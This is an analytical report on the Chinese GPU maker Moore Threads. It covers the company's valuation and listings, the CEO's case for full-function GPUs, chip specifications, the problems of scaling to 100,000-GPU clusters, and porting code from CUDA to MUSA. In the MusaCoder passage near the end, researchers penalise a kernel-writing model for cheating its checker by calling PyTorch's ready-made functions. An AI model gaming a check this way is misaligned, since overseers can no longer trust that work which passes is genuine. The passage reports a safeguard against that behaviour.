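At its share price on 4 December 2026, Moore Threads was worth about 128 billion yuan, or 32 times its revenue of 4.01 billion yuan over the twelve months to September. The offer price had valued it at 36 times its 2025 revenue, and the first close at 187 times. A year of revenue growth and a falling share price have brought the ratio of value to revenue back to roughly its level in the offering.

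A multiple of 32 is still high for a company that barely makes a profit. The brokerage Guotai Haitong justifies an even higher price, 663 yuan a share, by forecasting revenue of 30 billion yuan in 2028. To reach that, Moore Threads would have to sell more than seven times as much as it did in the past year, which it can do only if it finds enough manufacturing capacity.

The company announced on 9 August that it would seek a second listing, in Hong Kong, citing international expansion, recruitment and better governance. A chip-industry source told 财新网 that chip companies raise money while market conditions are good, even if they already have plenty, because trial production is expensive and cash helps them reserve supplies (*摩尔线程拟赴港上市 上半年营收同比增长147%*, 2026). Cambricon raised nearly 4 billion yuan in a share placement in October 2025, and MetaX announced its own plan to list in Hong Kong in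 June 2026.

Moore Threads gave itself 24 months from shareholder approval to complete its Hong Kong listing. The Standard reported in September that the company had filed confidentially, but in early December its only shares were still the 470 million in Shanghai. The Shanghai price more than halved between mid-August and 4 December. If Hong Kong investors base their price on it, the company would have to issue more than twice as many shares as in mid-August to raise the same sum.

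## Zhang's case for self-reliance and the evidence for it

Zhang wants Chinese customers to be able to buy every kind of GPU they need from Chinese companies. He bases his case on the beliefs that one GPU should handle every kind of GPU work and that China needs clusters of 100,000 GPUs. He made this case at a product launch in December 2025 and in speeches and interviews in 2026, some of which appeared in state media.

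### Zhang's argument

On 20 December 2025, two weeks after the Shanghai listing, Zhang presented new chips to developers in Beijing. He hoped the chips would mean that "you no longer need to wait for advanced foreign products", as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Nvidia Billionaire Unveils New AI Chips After China IPO Debut* (2025) reported.

Zhang made the case for full-function GPUs in his September 2026 interview with China News Service, the state news agency. He compared a GPU that runs only certain algorithms to a student who is good at one subject and neglects the rest. If China made only such chips, he said, it would still have to buy graphics chips abroad and its industry would still be at risk. He preferred to solve all the problems at once.

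He had made the argument about scale at the World Robot Conference on 21 August, in remarks carried by the Securities Times, a newspaper run by the People's Daily. He said that language models had passed a trillion parameters and robot models were growing toward that size, so growth to 100,000-GPU clusters was inevitable. In September he added that Moore Threads planned to start work on a cluster of that size this year.

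Zhang also conceded in the September interview that Chinese GPUs still trail the world's best. He expects their value for money to go from worse than that of foreign products to equal, and then to better. The concession is more persuasive than his praise for his own products because it goes against his commercial interest, although it also helps justify continued state support.

### One design for many uses

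Zhang gives a good reason for China to make graphics chips, but not for putting graphics and AI on the same chip. Two specialised Chinese companies could together replace the same imports, and Jingjia Micro and Lisuan already design graphics chips in China. A full-function design also does not reduce the dependence on foundries and memory makers.

Combining graphics and AI on one chip makes it larger, because graphics needs circuits that AI does not, such as units that turn triangles into pixels, fetch textures and trace rays of light. Fewer of these larger chips fit on a wafer, and each is more likely to contain a defect. If graphics circuits enlarged a 600-square-millimetre AI chip by 10%, on a process with 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the share of chips without defects would fall from 30% to 27%, according to the standard formula e^(−area × defect density). With fewer chips on each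 wafer as well, the foundry would get about 19% fewer good chips per wafer. (The figures are illustrative, and designers can recover some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts.) That would be a serious loss for a company that has to compete for scarce manufacturing capacity.

Graphics also takes a lot of engineering, because the driver software has to work with thousands of games and design programs. Moore Threads' S80 graphics card, released in 2022, had a higher peak computing rate than Nvidia's RTX 3060, but reviewers found it much slower in games. The same thousand or so research staff have to cover graphics, AI, simulation and video.

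Nvidia sells different chips for AI and graphics, all of which support CUDA. Only a small part of its H100 can do graphics, so it sells other chips for games and design work. Moore Threads is moving the same way. In December 2025 it presented Huashan for AI and Lushan for graphics, both based on its new Huagang architecture, and it is spending the proceeds of its listing on separate AI and graphics chips. "Full-function" therefore increasingly describes a shared architecture and software platform. This approach still serves Zhang's aim of making both kinds of chip in China, and it wastes less silicon.

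Companies have reported training larger models on AI-only chips. In *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), China Telecom's AI institute and Huawei describe training models of 105 billion to more than a trillion parameters on Huawei's Ascend chips, which can't render graphics. The largest model that Moore Threads reports having trained from scratch on its own GPUs has 236 billion parameters.

A full-function chip makes most sense for work that combines AI and simulation, such as training robots and self-driving cars in virtual scenes. ZeR0 (2026), in *国产GPU训出世界模型，登上国际榜单，首提三大AI工厂*, reported company figures for one driving-simulation model. A single S5000 reached 64.3% of the speed of a high-end foreign card, and eight reached 68.2%. The article identifies the foreign card only as "Hxxx", presumably an Nvidia H100 or H200. The S5000 was therefore about a third slower even in a field that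 suits its design.

### The S5000 and its successor

Moore Threads has released five chip architectures since 2020. The S5000 uses the fourth, Pinghu, and Huagang is the fifth. All the figures in the table come from the chips' makers. Huawei announced its figures in September 2025, before its chip went on sale.

| Chip | Peak rate on 8-bit numbers (trillion operations a second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB a second) |
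|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads S5000 | 1,000 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 4,500 | about 180 | about 8 |

The S5000 has about half the H200's peak rate but a third of its memory bandwidth. Bandwidth matters most when a model is generating an answer, because the GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory for each fragment of text. The S5000 takes a twentieth of a second to read its full 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model that filled it could generate at most 20 fragments a second for a single user. The same model could generate up to 60 on an H200.

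Moore Threads' advice to customers reflects this weakness. The company suggests using S5000s to process the user's question, which takes mostly arithmetic, and foreign GPUs with higher bandwidth to write the answer. ZeR0 reported a company test in which three S5000 servers and two servers of "Hxx" cards did the work of nine "Hxx" servers. That could save money for a customer who already owns Nvidia cards, but it's an awkward product for a company that promises independence from them.

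The company has better results in training. It says its system was 1.56 to 1.67 times as fast as a mainstream foreign GPU at training BEVFormer, a model that helps self-driving cars perceive the road. It does not name the GPU, which could be several years old.

Huashan is supposed to close much of the gap. Moore Threads said the chip's computing power, memory bandwidth and connections to other chips fall between those of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and Blackwell, which includes the B200. It also claimed more memory than either, according to Caixin's *Chinese GPU-Maker Moore Threads Unveils AI Chip to Rival Nvidia* (2025). The company said its Huagang architecture provides 50% more computing power in the same area and ten times the energy efficiency of its predecessor. No outside measurement has yet backed these figures. The company gave no production date at the launch,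 and its record delivery a year later consisted of S5000s, so Huashan is probably not yet shipping in volume. Nvidia presented Blackwell's successor, Rubin, in January 2026.

### Why ten times the GPUs is more than ten times as hard

Zhang said that a 100,000-GPU cluster was far more than ten times as hard to build as a 10,000-GPU one, and failure rates support his claim. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one for every 50,000 hours of GPU time. At that rate, a 10,000-GPU cluster would stop about every five hours and a 100,000-GPU cluster about every half hour.

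One failure normally stops the whole run because all the GPUs work on each step together. Engineers or their software must isolate the faulty machine, load the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since. If that takes 15 minutes, the smaller cluster loses about 5% of its time and the larger one loses half. Ten times as many GPUs would then do only about five times as much work. Zhang wants clusters to run stably for three to six months, and in six months the larger one would be interrupted almost 9,000 times. Its operators would have to make failures rarer, recover from them much faster, or keep the healthy machines working during recovery.

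Communication also gets harder as GPUs are added. The GPUs must combine their results at every step before they can start the next. With ten times as many GPUs and the same amount of text per step, each GPU does a tenth of the calculation, but exchanging the results takes at least as long. ByteDance engineers trained models on up to 12,288 Nvidia GPUs for *MegaScale* (2024) and called communication the major bottleneck. Even on 256 GPUs, communicating and calculating at the same time let them use 6.2 percentage points more of the GPUs' peak computing power.

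Moore Threads' answer is the MTT C256, which it first showed in July 2026. It holds 256 GPUs in two standard racks and connects them through a single layer of switches instead of several. The company claims a delay of less than a millionth of a second, according to TechNode's *Moore Threads packs 256 GPUs into its MTT C256 system* (2026). Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in a similar way, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips. A 100,000-GPU cluster would still need about 390 C256 systems and a slower network between them.

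Moore Threads says its Kuae clusters keep 95% of their efficiency as they grow. If that held for a tenfold increase, ten times as many GPUs would do 9.5 times as much work. But the company's July figures, as the Securities Times and ZeR0 reported them, don't include the cluster sizes it compared, and 95% is much easier to reach when a cluster grows from 1,000 to 2,000 GPUs than from 10,000 to 100,000.

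### Models trained on Kuae clusters

| Model | GPUs | Reported result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboBrain 2.5, for robots | 1,024 | Training error within 0.62% of a run on Nvidia GPUs | Technical paper |
| MoE-236B, a language model | about 10,000 | More than 90% of the time spent on useful training | Company |
| Wan2.1, for images and video | about 1,000 | Long, stable run | Company |
| EvoPhys-World, a world model | not given | First in one category of a Stanford benchmark for 37 days | Company, citing a public ranking |

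The best evidence comes from RoboBrain, a model with 8 billion parameters from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) describes two training runs, one on 1,024 Moore Threads GPUs and one on 512 Nvidia GPUs. Both used 8.3 million examples for general skills and 4.1 million for more specialised ones. The two versions ended with nearly the same error and similar test scores, so Moore Threads' hardware and software calculated accurately enough to train a working model. A few training settings differed, so the comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. The academy also used twice as many Moore Threads GPUs, which would give roughly equal peak computing power if the Nvidia cards were H100s.

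RoboBrain is small, however, and 1,024 GPUs is a hundredth of the scale Zhang has in mind. MoE-236B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each fragment of text, is the better test of size. It trained on more than 25 trillion fragments. Moore Threads built the training cluster with partners and says it was as stable and efficient as comparable foreign clusters.

The company hasn't said how long the run took, but a rough estimate is possible. It claims to use 40% of peak computing power on mixture-of-experts models. At that rate, if MoE-236B uses a tenth of its parameters at a time, which is typical, 10,000 S5000s would need about 11 days with 8-bit numbers or 23 days with 16-bit ones. Either run would test a large cluster for far less time than the three to six months Zhang describes.

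For ordinary models, which use all their parameters each time, Moore Threads claims 60% of peak. That would be an excellent result, but it depends on which peak rate the company used. *SpikingBrain* (2025) reports a more informative comparison, from training a model on GPUs made by its rival MetaX. With the same configuration, training reached 23.4% of peak on MetaX's chips and 25.8% on Nvidia's A800, and the MetaX run lasted more than two weeks without interruption. The model is unusual, so these percentages are a poor guide to how MetaX compares with Moore Threads, but a similar test on a large Kuae cluster would be far more convincing than Moore Threads' own percentages.

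A Peking University team used only S5000s to train EvoPhys-World, a model that generates virtual scenes that change over time. Its ranking is evidence that researchers can build a competitive model on the platform, but it shows little about how fast or cheaply the team did so.

### 20,000 GPUs delivered, 100,000 planned

On 6 December 2026 Moore Threads announced its largest delivery to a single cluster, 20,000 S5000s. The customer had installed and switched on all the cards and would use them mainly for training, according to 第一财经's *摩尔线程：面向大模型训练的2万卡全功能GPU产品已全部交付* (2026). At about 100,000 yuan a card, a typical price for Chinese accelerators, the order would be worth around 2 billion yuan, or half the company's revenue in the twelve months to September.

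The delivery is strong evidence that Moore Threads can obtain S5000s in quantity despite the Entity List. It is weaker evidence about training, because switching on 20,000 GPUs is much easier than running one job across them for months. The company called the delivery an interim stage of the project and warned that further orders were uncertain, according to 封面新闻's *2万张S5000交付 国产GPU万卡级规模落地AI训练* (2026). Moore Threads supplied only the GPUs. The customer, which it didn't name, led construction and ordered through equipment makers and distributors. On paper, the cluster has the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, a tenth of what xAI used for Grok 3.

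The 100,000-GPU cluster is a separate project and still only a plan. JD Cloud, the cloud business of the online retailer JD, announced it on 9 September 2026, according to TechNode's *JD Cloud plans 100,000-GPU computing cluster powered by Moore Threads* (2026). JD would use it to develop its JoyAI models and would rent capacity to other companies. If it uses S5000s, the cards alone would cost about 10 billion yuan at the same price, roughly two and a half times Moore Threads' revenue in the past year. The main obstacle may be the shortage of manufacturing capacity, a view 魏 also reported.

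Zhang's forecast about scale also matches government policy. Two days before JD's announcement, China's industry ministry called for clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more accelerators and for more use of domestic chips, according to the state-run Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026). Such clusters may therefore be inevitable partly because the state wants them. Government support makes the orders more likely but doesn't guarantee that the machines will work well.

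### Moving programs from CUDA to MUSA

How much work a customer must do to move its programs to MUSA depends on how it wrote them. Most AI developers use PyTorch, a toolkit that hides the details of the GPU. They can install Moore Threads' PyTorch extension and change the device name in their code from "cuda" to "musa". If they use only common operations, little else needs to change.

Programs written directly in CUDA take more work to convert. Moore Threads' conversion tool, Musify, replaces the names of CUDA functions with their MUSA equivalents. Developers then compile the code with the company's compiler and link it to its libraries, such as muDNN in place of Nvidia's cuDNN. Conversion fails where a program contains instructions in Nvidia's low-level language or calls a library function that MUSA lacks. Converted code can also run correctly but slowly, because it was tuned to the memory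 and thread layout of Nvidia's chips.

Outside developers have shown that CUDA and MUSA are similar enough to share code. The open-source project llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, compiles much of its CUDA code for MUSA using a file that maps CUDA names to MUSA names, with exceptions where the platforms differ. RoboBrain is evidence that a full training system can work too. Neither example shows how long a company would need to move years of its own CUDA code to MUSA, and there is little independent testing of that.

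The hardest part is often the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU. Moore Threads' own researchers acknowledge that moving new operations between platforms and optimising them by hand takes a lot of work. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MusaCoder*, used Moore Threads GPUs to train AI models to write kernels for both CUDA and MUSA. In early experiments their model got almost no kernels right for some basic operations, especially variants of convolution, which is common in image processing. It made mistakes in calculating the data's shape, locating it in memory and handling its edges.

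The researchers then added more examples of these operations and had the model practise against an automatic checker. The checker compiled each kernel, ran it, compared the results with PyTorch's and measured its speed. It also penalised the model for cheating by calling PyTorch's ready-made functions. In their tests, the final 27-billion-parameter model wrote correct and fast kernels more often than much larger general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The test tasks are short and self-contained, with a known right answer, so they are easier than converting a company's whole code base.

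If AI tools make it easy to convert CUDA code, customers will have less reason to stay with Nvidia. But the same tools could also help Huawei and Cambricon, whose software differs more from CUDA, and Moore Threads would then lose some of the advantage of its CUDA compatibility.
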